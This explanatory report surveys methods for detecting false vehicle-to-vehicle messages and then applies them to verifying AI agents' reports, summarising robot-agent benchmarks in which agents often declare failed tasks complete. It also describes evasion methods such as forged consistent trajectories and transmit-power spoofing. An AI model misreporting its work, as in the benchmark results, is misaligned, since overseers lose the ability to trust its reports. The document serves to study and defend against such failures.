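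In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas compare two learned detectors on this kind of data. One uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the program for correct decisions and penalizes it for wrong ones, most heavily for a missed attack. The other is XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The table gives their F1 scores on the complete data and on the same data with 20% of the values deleted at random.

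| Attack | Reinforcement learning, complete data | XGBoost, complete data | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Constant offset | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Reinforcement learning scores highest in every row on complete data, but it loses that lead when an attacker exploits missing values. Sedar and Kalalas simulated an attacker who fills in missing values with ordinary-looking numbers. With 1% of the values missing at random, this attacker evaded the reinforcement learning detector in 72% of attempts and XGBoost in 5%. The reinforcement learning detector still classified 90% of all messages correctly, so its accuracy gave little indication of these evasions.

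The score of 0.98 against the constant offset is surprising, since comparing successive positions cannot reveal one. The detector may have learned where Luxembourg's roads are. An offset puts many of the reported positions off the road, and a program trained on one small area could learn to recognize those positions. If so, this way of detecting offsets would work only in Luxembourg.

Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, in *Physics Joins AI* (2025), prevent this shortcut by giving their neural network only the differences between messages. They train it on eight kinds of misbehavior, which do not include the constant offset. They combine the network with a set of physical rules, and when the two disagree, they use the result with the higher confidence.

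For *VeReMi NextGen*, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) simulate the German city of Ingolstadt and use separate parts of it for training and testing, so memorizing roads does not help a detector. The dataset has 15 attacks, cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, and a label in every message. VeReMi's *Datasets* page reports that these attacks are harder to detect than those in the *Extension*, which suggests that scores on the older data were high partly because the tests were easy.

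Cars could also train a detector together by exchanging what their programs have learned. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) found that this helps cars with little data of their own, but that attackers can degrade the shared detector by feeding it corrupted updates or jamming the exchange.

### From false messages to collisions

These tests replay stored messages, so a detector's decision cannot change the traffic. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) instead let simulated cars act on the messages they receive. Their one-hour simulation has 1,870 vehicles, including 374 attackers and 150 honest vehicles that adjust their speed to incoming messages. The researchers ran it once without attacks, once for each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine together.

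The run without attacks had 66 collisions, and the run with false reports of speed and related motion had 105. The other runs had between 60 and 76. Attackers who flooded the radio channel sent about twice as many messages as in most other runs, yet that run had only 65 collisions. Each figure comes from one run, and all the runs used the same random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. The increase of 39 is harder to attribute to chance, although a car was acting on a false message at the time of only 17 of the 105 collisions.

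According to the logs, one of the crashes began when a stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 m/s. The car behind it, moving at 0.57 m/s, treated the road ahead as clearing and set itself a target speed of 18 m/s. Two seconds later it hit the stationary car at 6.57 m/s. The 42 m/s speed limit in VCADS would have caught the false report, but ETSI's 70 m/s limit would not. The simple speed check would have caught it easily, because the reported position was not changing.

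In another case, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and car A behind it began to move. Car A then truthfully reported its own motion, and car B set off in response. Car B had no false message to reject, so a check can stop such a chain only at the first receiver.

The simulation overstates some of the danger. Real traffic of this size does not produce 66 collisions an hour, and the researchers switched off the simulator's safe-speed rule whenever a car was following a command from its safety applications. A real driver would often see the stationary car and brake. Gaber and colleagues have not yet added a detector, so their results show the harm from false messages but not how much harm a check would prevent.

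In other work, a detector's warnings change how cars drive in platoons, which are lines of cars that follow each other closely under automatic control. When the detector of Ghiro and colleagues raises a warning, the platoon breaks up and each car goes back to driving on its own. In a related master's thesis, Franceschini found that a detector with this kind of breakup protocol prevented almost all the simulated accidents that misbehavior would have caused. The detector could not reliably distinguish between kinds of misbehavior, but a platoon can break up safely without that information.

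### How much simulated attacks say about real ones

Simulation results are most convincing when they show that a check fails. If the distance-moved check cannot catch random positions in clean simulated data, it will not catch them on a road either. Comparisons between checks are less reliable, since the ranking of the two learned detectors reversed once an attacker exploited missing data.

Detection rates from simulation carry over least well to real roads. The researchers chose to make 10% to 30% of the cars attackers, which raises precision far above what it would be if attackers were rare. They also wrote the attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a published check and stay within its limits. The cars in *VeReMi* also send one message a second instead of ten, which changes how noise affects the speed check.

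Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of local misbehavior detection algorithm on embedded devices*, moved a detector from simulation to small computers suitable for test vehicles. They expect problems from noisy sensors, satellite positioning errors among tall buildings and vehicles that block the view. Simulations can include such errors, but only those their designers anticipated, and few would have anticipated a city where almost every car reports an elevation below zero.

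Some papers overlook the difference between simulated and real driving data. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025) lists *VeReMi* among "real-world autonomous driving datasets", although every car in it is simulated.

### Trying out checks for AI agents

A company that wants to check an AI agent's reports against door contacts and cameras could begin by building its own labeled collection. It would store the agent's commands and reports, the sensor readings and a separate record of what happened. For the loading door, a person could go and look, then record what they saw. Someone also has to decide how large an error makes a report false, for example whether a door that stops two centimeters above the floor counts as closed. *VeReMi NextGen* treats small deviations as legitimate. If several companies share their collections, they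 can compare checks on the same cases and test each check on data from buildings that weren't used to design it.

Results should be reported separately for each type of falsehood. Checking the agent's reports against the command log would expose a report of a command that the agent never sent, but not a report based on an old status. A single detection rate would hide that gap, and the company could raise the rate just by adding more invented commands to the test.

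Before the check can block the agent or call the guard, it should run for some weeks on ordinary work and only record what it would have rejected. Staff can then look into each kind of failure, and may find a camera whose clock is three minutes slow or a contact mounted on the wrong door. Depending on the cause, they can make a repair or set a new limit. Each new building needs its own trial, because a limit that causes no trouble in one building may reject nearly every honest report in another.

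## Comparing a vehicle's report with an independent measurement

An attacker who controls all the fields in successive messages and keeps them consistent with each other passes every check on the messages' contents. Andrade Salazar and colleagues concede that VCADS cannot detect such an attacker. The attacker can pick a path for an invented car, then use the same equations of motion as the receiver to calculate the speed, heading and acceleration that a real car on that path would report.

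*Physical Layer Plausibility Checks for Misbehavior Detection in V2X Networks* (Petit and Starobinski, 2019) describes an attack on a system that controls traffic lights using messages from approaching vehicles. The attacker reported a false position, speed and acceleration that agreed with each other, and could make drivers' journeys through the intersection many times longer.

A receiver can expose this sender only with evidence from outside the message. It can use the fact that the message arrived at all, the strength of the radio signal, its own radar and cameras, or reports from other vehicles.

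### Radio range

Receiving a message is the easiest outside evidence to obtain, and it shows that the transmitter is within radio range. The 300 m limit in VCADS relies on this, and engineers call such a limit an acceptance range threshold.

The right limit depends on the place. Van der Heijden and colleagues give a typical range of 100 to 500 m, which depends heavily on nearby buildings. Messages in the simulations by So and colleagues travel up to 800 m.

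Any false position inside the limit passes the check. A car 300 m ahead of the receiver can report a position 300 m behind it, an error of 600 m, and still pass. The check is therefore better suited to catching wildly wrong positions, and it was weak in *VeReMi* against random offsets of up to 300 m.

Several receivers can check a claimed position better than one. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe a scheme in which a car asks its neighbors whether they can hear an unknown sender. It asks some neighbors that should be able to hear a car at the claimed position and others that should be too far away. If the distant ones hear the sender and the close ones don't, the position is probably false. However, the car depends on its neighbors to answer honestly.

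### Signal strength

A radio signal weakens with distance, so its strength on arrival roughly indicates how far away the transmitter is. To establish what is normal, So and colleagues grouped honest messages by the distance between sender and receiver, in steps of one meter, and calculated the average signal strength and standard deviation for each group. A message counts as anomalous if its signal strength is more than three standard deviations from the average for the claimed distance. For example, the signal from a car that claims to be 200 m away should not be as strong as the signal from one at 50 m.

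A single anomalous message may be due to interference, so the researchers compared three rules for rejecting a sender. The first rule rejects the sender after one anomalous message. The majority rule waits until most of the sender's messages are anomalous. The weighted rule keeps a running score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × m

Here m is 1 for a normal message and 0 for an anomalous one, and α sets how much the latest message counts. With α at 0.2, three anomalous messages in a row lower a score from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51. The receiver rejects the sender once its score falls below that of almost every honest car.

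So and colleagues tested the rules on *VeReMi*'s five attacks. They reran the simulations to record where each receiver was, and collected more than 400,000 messages for each attack. They compared the rules with two learned classifiers that examine only message contents. The table shows the share of attackers detected by the rules and, in each row, by the better classifier.

| Attack | Message contents | One anomalous message | Majority | Weighted score |
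|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 83% | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| Constant offset | 19% | 73% | 42% | 72% |
| Random position | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random offset | 88% | 81% | 28% | 80% |
| Sudden stop | 46% | 71% | 45% | 71% |
| All five together | 65% | 84% | 63% | 84% |

The researchers prefer the weighted score, which detected 83.73% of attackers overall with a precision of 95.91%. Rejecting a sender after one anomalous message found slightly more attackers, but its precision was lower, at 93%. Almost all the senders that the majority rule rejected were attackers, but it missed more than a third of the attackers.

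Checking signal strength helps most against the constant offset, which leaves the contents of the messages consistent. Checking the contents works better against random offsets, because the jumps between reported positions are easy to see, while many of the offsets are small enough to look like ordinary variation in the signal.

These results are probably better than a car would achieve on the road, because So and colleagues chose the α that classified the most senders correctly in the test itself and recalculated the normal signal strengths for each test. A real car would need figures collected earlier in the same surroundings. The researchers suggest that roadside units could supply these figures, though a compromised unit could then mislead every car that relied on it. They also compared their simulated signals with recordings from real roads, but only to confirm that signal strength falls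 with distance in a similar way.

Andrade Salazar and colleagues object that a sender can fake its signal strength by changing its transmit power. In reply, So and colleagues argue that changing the power can fool only one receiver, because the others are at different distances. *Self-reliant misbehavior detection in V2X networks* (So, 2019), the thesis behind this work, assumes an attacker who transmits at fixed power from a single place.

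Suppose received power falls with the square of the distance. An attacker is 50 m from car A but claims to be 100 m away. At full power, A would receive four times the power it expects, so the attacker transmits at a quarter of full power and A accepts the position. Car B is further along the road, 150 m from the attacker and 100 m from the claimed position, so it receives only a ninth of the power it expects.

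B can therefore detect the attack, but A, the target, learns of it only if B sends a warning that A trusts. An attacker with several antennas could also direct a beam at A so that B receives nothing. A check that assumes fixed transmission power may also reject honest cars, because European standards allow them to change their power when the radio channel is crowded.

A receiver can also estimate a vehicle's distance from the time its signal takes to arrive. But radio waves travel 30 m in a tenth of a microsecond, so if the sender's and receiver's clocks disagree by even that much, the estimate is useless for placing a car in a lane. Van der Heijden and colleagues criticize one such proposal for ignoring clock errors and delays in the radio equipment.

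### The receiver's own radar and camera

A radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) measures a car's distance and direction from the receiver, while the message gives a latitude and longitude. To compare them, the receiver uses its own position and heading to calculate the detected car's position on the map. The residual is the distance between that position and the reported one.

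The sensor's error, the errors in both cars' satellite positions, and the error in the receiver's heading all affect this comparison. With conventional sensors, a threshold that accepts 95% of honest reports has to allow a difference of about 3.5 m along the road. The sideways allowance has to grow with distance, because a one-degree error in direction shifts the result by 0.2 m at 10 m but by 1.2 m at 70 m.

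The constant 292 m offset in *VeReMi* would fail this test if the receiver had a clear view. A false position 1.5 m from the true one would usually pass. Since a lane is about 3.5 m wide, a car near the edge of its lane could, with that error, claim to be in the next one.

The receiver also has to match each message to the right object. Most cars still have no V2X equipment, and an attacker at the roadside could send a message claiming the position of one of them. The radar would confirm that a car is there, but not that the car sent the message, so the attacker could add a false report of hard braking. The radar could still expose that report by measuring the car's speed.

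An empty radar picture is evidence against a report only if nothing blocks the view. Andrade Salazar and colleagues point out that this check covers only vehicles within sensor range. It therefore can't be used where V2X is most useful, such as when a truck hides a stopped car. Another vehicle with a better view could measure the stopped car's position and broadcast the result. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe a proposal in which vehicles preferably query oncoming cars, which have often just passed the place in question.

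Attackers can also target the sensors. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021), in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, note that researchers have demonstrated attacks on automotive radar, lidar and cameras. Van der Heijden and colleagues consider it an open question whether an attacker could deceive a car's sensors while sending the car matching false messages.

In another attack that Ansari and colleagues describe, the victim's sensors work correctly. The attacker invents several cars and reports that one has braked hard in front of the victim. The sensors find no such car, but the victim gives sensors and messages equal weight, so it switches to a fail-safe mode. The attacker has disrupted the drive even though the check detected the conflict.

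### Honest majorities and invented witnesses

When a car's own sensors cannot check a report, the car can compare it with reports from other vehicles. The simplest method is a majority vote. If four cars report a clear road and one reports a crash, the receiving car accepts that the road is clear. This works only if most of the cars that respond have working sensors and accurately report what they detect.

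An honest majority among all cars doesn't guarantee one at a particular place. Five attackers in a city of 100,000 cars are a tiny minority, but at night they could be the only vehicles near a certain intersection. In a Sybil attack, a single car poses as several, so it doesn't need accomplices. Van der Heijden and colleagues say the direct remedy is to prevent a car from using several pseudonyms at once.

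Receivers can also look for signs that several identities share one radio. If the signals of five supposed cars always grow stronger and weaker together, they probably come from the same transmitter. Comparing the signals over time works better than judging distance from a single reading, because obstacles affect all five alike. The method fails if the attacker uses more than one radio. Invented cars also tend to appear and disappear as a group, whereas real cars take different routes. However, receivers need time to notice this, and real cars in a traffic jam also stay together.

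Requiring more confirmations makes deception harder but delays true warnings. If a car needs three confirmations before it accepts a crash report, it will ignore the first driver to report a crash on an empty road. Some proposals therefore lower the required number as the car gets closer to the reported hazard.

### Choosing the explanation with the fewest attackers

*Method and apparatus for detecting and correcting malicious data* (Golle, Greene and colleagues, 2006), a patent application filed in 2004, describes how a car can resolve conflicting claims by counting attackers instead of votes. Each car collects its own observations and those that others claim, and tests them against rules such as "two cars cannot be in the same place at the same time." If the claims conflict, the car searches for explanations that label some senders as malicious and others as invented, so that the remaining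 claims agree. It chooses the explanation with the fewest malicious senders, because a conspiracy of many cars is harder to organize than an attack by one.

Suppose car M tells car A that car X has stopped around the next bend. X sends messages too. Cars B and C have just passed the spot and report an empty road. There are two main explanations:

- M is lying and has invented X, which takes one attacker.
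- B and C are both lying, which takes two attackers.

A therefore believes B and C. If M invented three more cars that confirmed the story, M's side would win a vote by five to two. But the first explanation would still need only one attacker, because one car can invent any number of others.

The count works only if A knows that B and C are separate cars. Otherwise, B could be lying and could have invented C, so each explanation would need one attacker. Golle and colleagues say that a car in this situation should accept only the claims that the best explanations have in common, so A would remain unsure about X.

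To tell its neighbors apart, a car has to link each message to a physical source. Golle and colleagues suggest sending messages by visible or infrared light, so that a camera can see which car each one comes from. This would also prevent the roadside attacker in the earlier example from sending messages that appear to come from someone else's car. Cars can extend the method beyond their own view. If car A has established that B and C are separate cars, and both report that D and E are separate cars, A can accept this on the assumption that B and C are not both lying.

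The simplest explanation may still be wrong. If two real cars collude against one honest witness, the rule wrongly treats the witness as the source of the false data. A car surrounded by attackers may detect no conflict, though Golle and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to keep a moving car surrounded for long. Attackers who know the rule can also hide an attack behind a simpler but false explanation. The rule's inventors propose changing how cars rank explanations as attackers change their methods.

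Van der Heijden and colleagues object that the detection method assumes cars can share all their observations immediately, which would take more radio capacity than the cars have. They also note that nobody had evaluated whether the method was feasible, although later researchers used it as a guideline.

### Checking reports about other objects

Newer V2X services let vehicles report what their sensors detect as well as where they are. A collective perception message lists detected objects, such as pedestrians and cars without V2X. It also describes the sender's sensors and can mark areas as empty. Other cars can then receive information about a pedestrian their own sensors can't detect.

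These messages provide more evidence for checking other reports, but they also give attackers more to falsify. Ansari and colleagues identified 16 attacks and rated two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. In one attack, a car whose sensors reach 100 m claims a range of 200 m and reports an object 190 m away. In another, a car marks an occupied area as empty, and a receiver cannot disprove this on its own until its own sensors can observe the area.

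If vehicle A reports a pedestrian in a place that vehicle B can also see, B should report the pedestrian too. If B doesn't, either A invented the pedestrian or B left the pedestrian out, so Ansari and colleagues would treat both vehicles with more suspicion. B may not be at fault, though, because someone could have blinded its sensors from outside.

Such comparisons need several cars to report the same object. But when the radio channel is busy, the European rules for these messages have cars leave out objects that others have already reported. Ansari and colleagues ask the standards bodies to allow some repetition.

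Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, divide a simulated roundabout into small cells and combine the reports of up to six vehicles to estimate which cells are occupied. They calculate which cells each vehicle should be able to see from its position, given the objects in its way. This allows three checks:

1. An object that a vehicle reports must be somewhere that the vehicle can see.
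2. If a vehicle claims to be in another vehicle's view, that other vehicle should report seeing it.
3. Vehicles that can see the same cell should agree on whether it is occupied.

The number of disputed cells shows how serious a conflict is. The researchers treat a vehicle that disagrees with several others as less reliable than one that disagrees with a single vehicle, so this method also relies on an honest majority.

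The table shows how well the combined picture matched the simulated roundabout. Recall is the share of occupied cells that the system found, and precision is the share of cells it marked as occupied that really were. The last two columns show the results when a random error with a standard deviation of 2 m is added to the vehicles' positions.

| Vehicles | Area covered | Recall | Precision | Recall with 2 m error | Precision with 2 m error |
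|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6% | 81.7% | 93.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 91.7% | 83.1% | 80.2% | 67.8% |
| 6 | 85.6% | 93.8% | 87.5% | 80.8% | 70.2% |

Sharing greatly enlarges the area that vehicles can check but also makes them mark more empty cells as occupied. The experiments tested positioning errors, not attackers, so they do not show how often the three checks would catch a lie.

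The system also takes each vehicle's position from that vehicle's own reports. Antonopoulos and colleagues chose this because they expect a car's own instruments to locate it more accurately, and because matching other cars' observations to the right vehicle proved unreliable in simulation. As a result, a car that adds a constant offset to its reported position also shifts every object it reports. Other vehicles can notice the conflict where their views overlap with the dishonest car's, but not in places that only it can see.

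### What makes a measurement independent

Antonopoulos and colleagues combine reports using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a sensor reports an occupied cell as occupied 90% of the time and an empty cell as occupied 10% of the time. If the cell is equally likely to be occupied or empty at first, one report of "occupied" raises the probability that it is occupied to 90%. A second raises it to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%. This calculation assumes that the reports are independent.

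A measurement is independent of a report if it meets three conditions:

1. Separate control. The reporter cannot set or change the measurement. An AI agent that can alter its own sensors fails this condition.
2. Separate causes of error. Whatever makes the report wrong does not also make the measurement wrong. If tall buildings shift two cars' satellite positions by the same 5 m, the distance between the reported positions still matches the radar, though both cars are in the wrong place on the map.
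3. Separate channel. The measurement reaches the checker by a route that the reporter does not carry. A witness's message fails this condition if it comes from the same radio as the report it supports.

None of the outside sources meets all three conditions in every situation.

| Evidence | Separate control | Separate causes of error | Separate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio range | Partly: a stronger transmitter reaches further | Mostly: range depends on buildings and power | No: the evidence is the sender's own signal |
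| Signal strength | Partly: the sender sets the power | Mostly: obstacles and interference affect it | No: the evidence is the sender's own signal |
| Receiver's radar or camera | Yes, unless an attacker deceives the sensor | Mostly: the comparison still uses satellite positions | Yes |
| Other vehicles' reports | Only if the vehicles are real and not conspiring | Only if their sensors don't share a fault | Only if they use different radios |

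Suppose two cameras watch the loading door, and each mistakes an open door for a closed one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss an open door 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. But if both use the same software, and glare from the same lamp causes every mistake, this shared fault makes both miss an open door 10% of the time, as often as one camera would alone.

Sharing only some of the faults is nearly as bad. Suppose glare makes both cameras miss an open door 5% of the time, and unrelated faults account for the rest of each camera's 10% error rate. Both cameras then miss an open door about 5.3% of the time. Adding more cameras of the same kind cannot reduce this below 5%, because glare affects them all. If one camera is instead paired with a door contact that is also wrong 10% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, both miss an open door only 1% of the time.

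## False completion reports by AI agents that control robots

Researchers have measured how often AI agents falsely report that a task is complete, as in the invented example of an agent that reports an open loading door as closed. They let agents operate robot arms, record where the objects end up, and compare the record with the agents' reports. In most of these experiments, the agent has camera images of the result before it reports.

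### Claims and outcomes in RUIBench

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents 30 simulated tasks, such as setting a table, using a balance to find a fake coin and pressing a graphics card into its slot. The agents were Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code and Codex are programs for software work that let a model call tools. In these tests, the tools moved the robot.

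The researchers mainly wanted to compare 13 interfaces, or sets of commands for moving the robot. Twelve of these came from six kinds of command, ranging from joint angles to whole operations such as "pick" and "place", each of which the agent issued either one at a time or in short programs. In the thirteenth, the agent could choose freely.

The agents worked from color and depth images and readings of the robot's joints and gripper. Reaching the goal did not end an episode, so the agent had to decide when it had finished. An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. A separate program then judged success from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent never saw the result.

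Bai and colleagues studied the claims in one run of every task with every interface, or 390 episodes per agent. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 117 of 390 | 110 of 390 |
| Episodes that the agent declared complete | 369 of 390 | 358 of 390 |
| False claims as a share of all completion claims | 96 of 369, or 26.0% | 78 of 358, or 21.8% |
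| False claims as a share of failed episodes | 96 of 117, or 82.1% | 78 of 110, or 70.9% |

The third row is the relevant one for someone who receives a completion report, and it shows that about one claim in four was wrong. The last row shows how rarely the agents revealed a failure.

The claims were also weak evidence of success. Claude Code succeeded in 70% of all its episodes and in 74% of those it declared complete. For Codex, the figures were 72% and 78%. A claim of completion should therefore raise a supervisor's confidence by only four to six percentage points.

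Either share can move in the opposite direction from the number of false claims. With three of the command types, Claude Code declared 71.1% of its failures complete when it issued commands one at a time and 86.4% when it wrote programs. The number of false claims still fell from 27 to 19, because writing programs reduced the failures from 38 to 22 in 90 episodes.

All these figures come from simulation. When the researchers ran five of the tasks on a real arm, Claude Code's success rate fell from 80% to 39% and Codex's from 75% to 57%. If the agents report completion as often on the real arm, a much larger share of their reports will be false.

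### What the last images showed

After every reply that moved an arm, the agent received new images from all the cameras. Bai and colleagues gave a judge the last images that each agent had received before its claim. The judge was GPT-6 Astra in a new conversation that included the task instruction and the hint but none of the agent's history.

The judge recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's, so it was not simply rejecting every claim. So most of the time, the agent already had the evidence against its own claim. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

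The judge's results cover 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune, and one that neither agent completed. Across all 30 tasks, images would probably expose a smaller share of the false claims.

In one episode, Codex had to line up dominoes so that a pendulum would topple them onto a bell. It declared the task complete and added that "one blue domino fell during handling". The fallen domino broke the chain, so the remark contradicted the claim. A person reading the whole report might have noticed the contradiction, but a program that reduced the report to a typed claim (chain, complete, now) would have discarded the remark.

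### Rates in other robot experiments

In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), each agent made 75 attempts at simulated tasks and had to end each attempt by setting a success field to true or false. The table shows what three of the agents reported after failing.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Reported failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
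| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' own software | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |

These shares are far below the 70.9% and 82.1% in *RUIBench*, partly because many attempts hit a limit on time or tool calls before the agent could report. Excluding those attempts, Claude Opus 5 claimed success in about half of its failures and GPT-6 Astra in 3 of 17.

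An explicit field for failure may make failure easier to report. But the agents in *RUIBench* could also give up, and the tasks differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the field helped. Of Claude Opus 5's success claims, 27% were false in both versions, close to the 26.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *RUIBench*. For GPT-6 Astra, 5% were false, compared with 21.8% in *RUIBench*. An error rate measured on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even for the same model.

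In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided 22 simulated tasks into subtasks and found false success claims on 24% to 39% of the subtasks that agents attempted. They also counted moving on to the next subtask too early as a false claim, even if the agent never said it had finished. Some tolerances are so small that an agent could easily miss an error. For example, one beam has to be within 0.6 mm of its target sideways.

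The same researchers also showed GPT-6 Astra a recording of a successful attempt at the task it was given. Its average score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, but 12 of its 50 trials with the recording ended in a false success claim, the same number as without it.

When an agent's report disagrees with the judged result, the agent is not always wrong. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on robot agents, one agent reported that it had lowered bread into a toaster, but the bread had not gone down. In other failed trials, the instruction was ambiguous, and the agent and the program that judged success interpreted it differently.

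### Why checks on single actions are not enough

An action-level check tests whether one step worked, for example whether the gripper is holding the cup. A task-level check tests whether the robot has achieved the goal. Action-level checks are easier to build because a few of them can be reused across many tasks, so Bai and colleagues tried them as a remedy for false claims.

The researchers added a check after each grasp and each placement that used the robot's readings and camera measurements. The checks agreed with human-verified labels in 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. They then ran 60 episodes without the checks, 60 in which the agent learned of failed actions, and 60 in which the software also retried those actions automatically.

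| Version | Failed episodes | Failures declared complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Agent learns of failed actions | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Software also retries failed actions | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The falling percentages overstate the benefit. Automatic retries produced the lowest share of false claims only because more episodes failed, and the number of false claims was one higher than with no check. The success rate fell from 73.3% to 66.7%, though with 60 episodes per version the drop may be due to chance. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections fixed a failed grasp.

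Even perfect checks on individual actions would miss some failures. On the real arm, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking their spacing, and the agent declared the task complete. Dominoes can stand exactly where the agent meant to put them and still be too far apart for the chain to fall. The arm may also knock over a piece it placed correctly earlier, or the agent may carry out every step of a wrong plan.

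Limits on single fields in a vehicle message have the same weakness, since a parked car that reports a speed of 40 m/s can pass all of them. An action-level check on the loading door might confirm that the motor started and the door began to move, but a pallet could still be in the doorway. The guard needs a check on the doorway itself, made after the last action that could have changed it.

### Reaching a goal and reporting it

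An agent can also do the job and fail to report it. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored task completion and reporting separately in 1,000 episodes set in simulated homes. The agent saw one first-person image per step and received no signal that an action had worked. It had to end each episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed". One score counted the episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and the other counted those in which it also reported this correctly.

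The researchers tested 20 models, which are older than those in *RUIBench*. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 650 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL reported it correctly less than half the time. In 201 episodes, InternVL reached the goal but never reported it, and usually kept moving until it ran out of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 falsely claimed success in 65% of all episodes. A check on claims could catch Claude Sonnet 4's false claims, but it would have nothing to test when InternVL made no claim.

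In 125 of the episodes, the agent only had to report the state of an object that was visible from the start. GPT-5.4 ended 116 of them with the object in view but reported the state correctly in only 90. In one episode, the object was a closed microwave. From the same first image, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reported "closed" and Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported "open". Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from the microwave and then reported "closed". Its report counted as false even though the door was closed, because the agent did not have the required view when it reported.

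Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents when an object was out of reach or an obstacle blocked their path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal 13.9 percentage points more often, and its correct reports rose almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correct reports rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting. The feedback helped most where the model already tended to report correctly.

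A warning in the instructions made little difference. The standard instructions told agents not to claim success just because the scene looked right. Removing this warning for 20 versions of openly available models changed the share of episodes completed and correctly reported by at most 4.8 percentage points.

### Mistake, habit or deception

An agent that falsely reports completion may have misread the images, reported the outcome it expected without checking them, or known that the task had failed and claimed otherwise.

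Misreading is the most likely explanation for the microwave error. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had not tried to open or close the door, so it could not have been assuming that its own action had worked. Misreading explains less in Codex's case, because the same model recognized most of the failures when given the same images in a new conversation.

However, the new conversation changed several things at once. The judge had one question and a few images, while the agent had a long record of its own work and nobody asked it whether it had succeeded. It may also matter that the agent had done the work itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that older models often rated their own code and computer actions more favorably in the conversation that produced them than in a new one.

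Other evidence suggests that agents may report success out of habit. For ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65% to 88% of the false success claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning that it was no closer to its target and no relevant object had changed. The researchers suggest that the model either misjudged the scene or used the report as its default way to end an episode, but they say that they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their experiment.

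A robot can falsely report success without an AI model. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, a 2026 study of simulated robots, used fixed scripts to move the arms and a simple rule to signal success based on the robot's own joint and gripper readings. The rule sometimes signaled success when the object was in the wrong place.

Deception requires more than a false statement. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes it from hallucination, the unintended production of false content, on the grounds that deception is strategic. *DecepEval* (2026), a test for agents that do software work, counts a report as deceptive only if the agent had received evidence against it, and excludes honest disclosure. Codex had received such evidence about the fallen domino, but it also mentioned the domino in its report, which suggests that it was not trying to hide it.

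Researchers can check an agent's written reasoning for signs that it knew its claim was false. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents for which honesty conflicted with confidentiality and finishing a task. Of 140 agents built on openly available models, 41 made false claims, and 20 of those had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of the 20 then talked themselves out of this doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Even a full record of an agent's reasoning may therefore not show clearly whether it intended to deceive.

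Another method is to ask the agent about its false claims afterwards. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) treats the number of false claims that an agent admits as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the number it does not admit as an upper bound on hallucination. Both bounds can be loose, since a deceptive agent may also lie when asked.

The main results from *RUIBench* and *Done, But Not Sure* come from comparing agents' claims with outcomes and images. They show that agents often misreport physical facts when they have the evidence, but they don't show that any agent meant to mislead. An experiment on deception would also have to vary what the agent could gain from a false claim.

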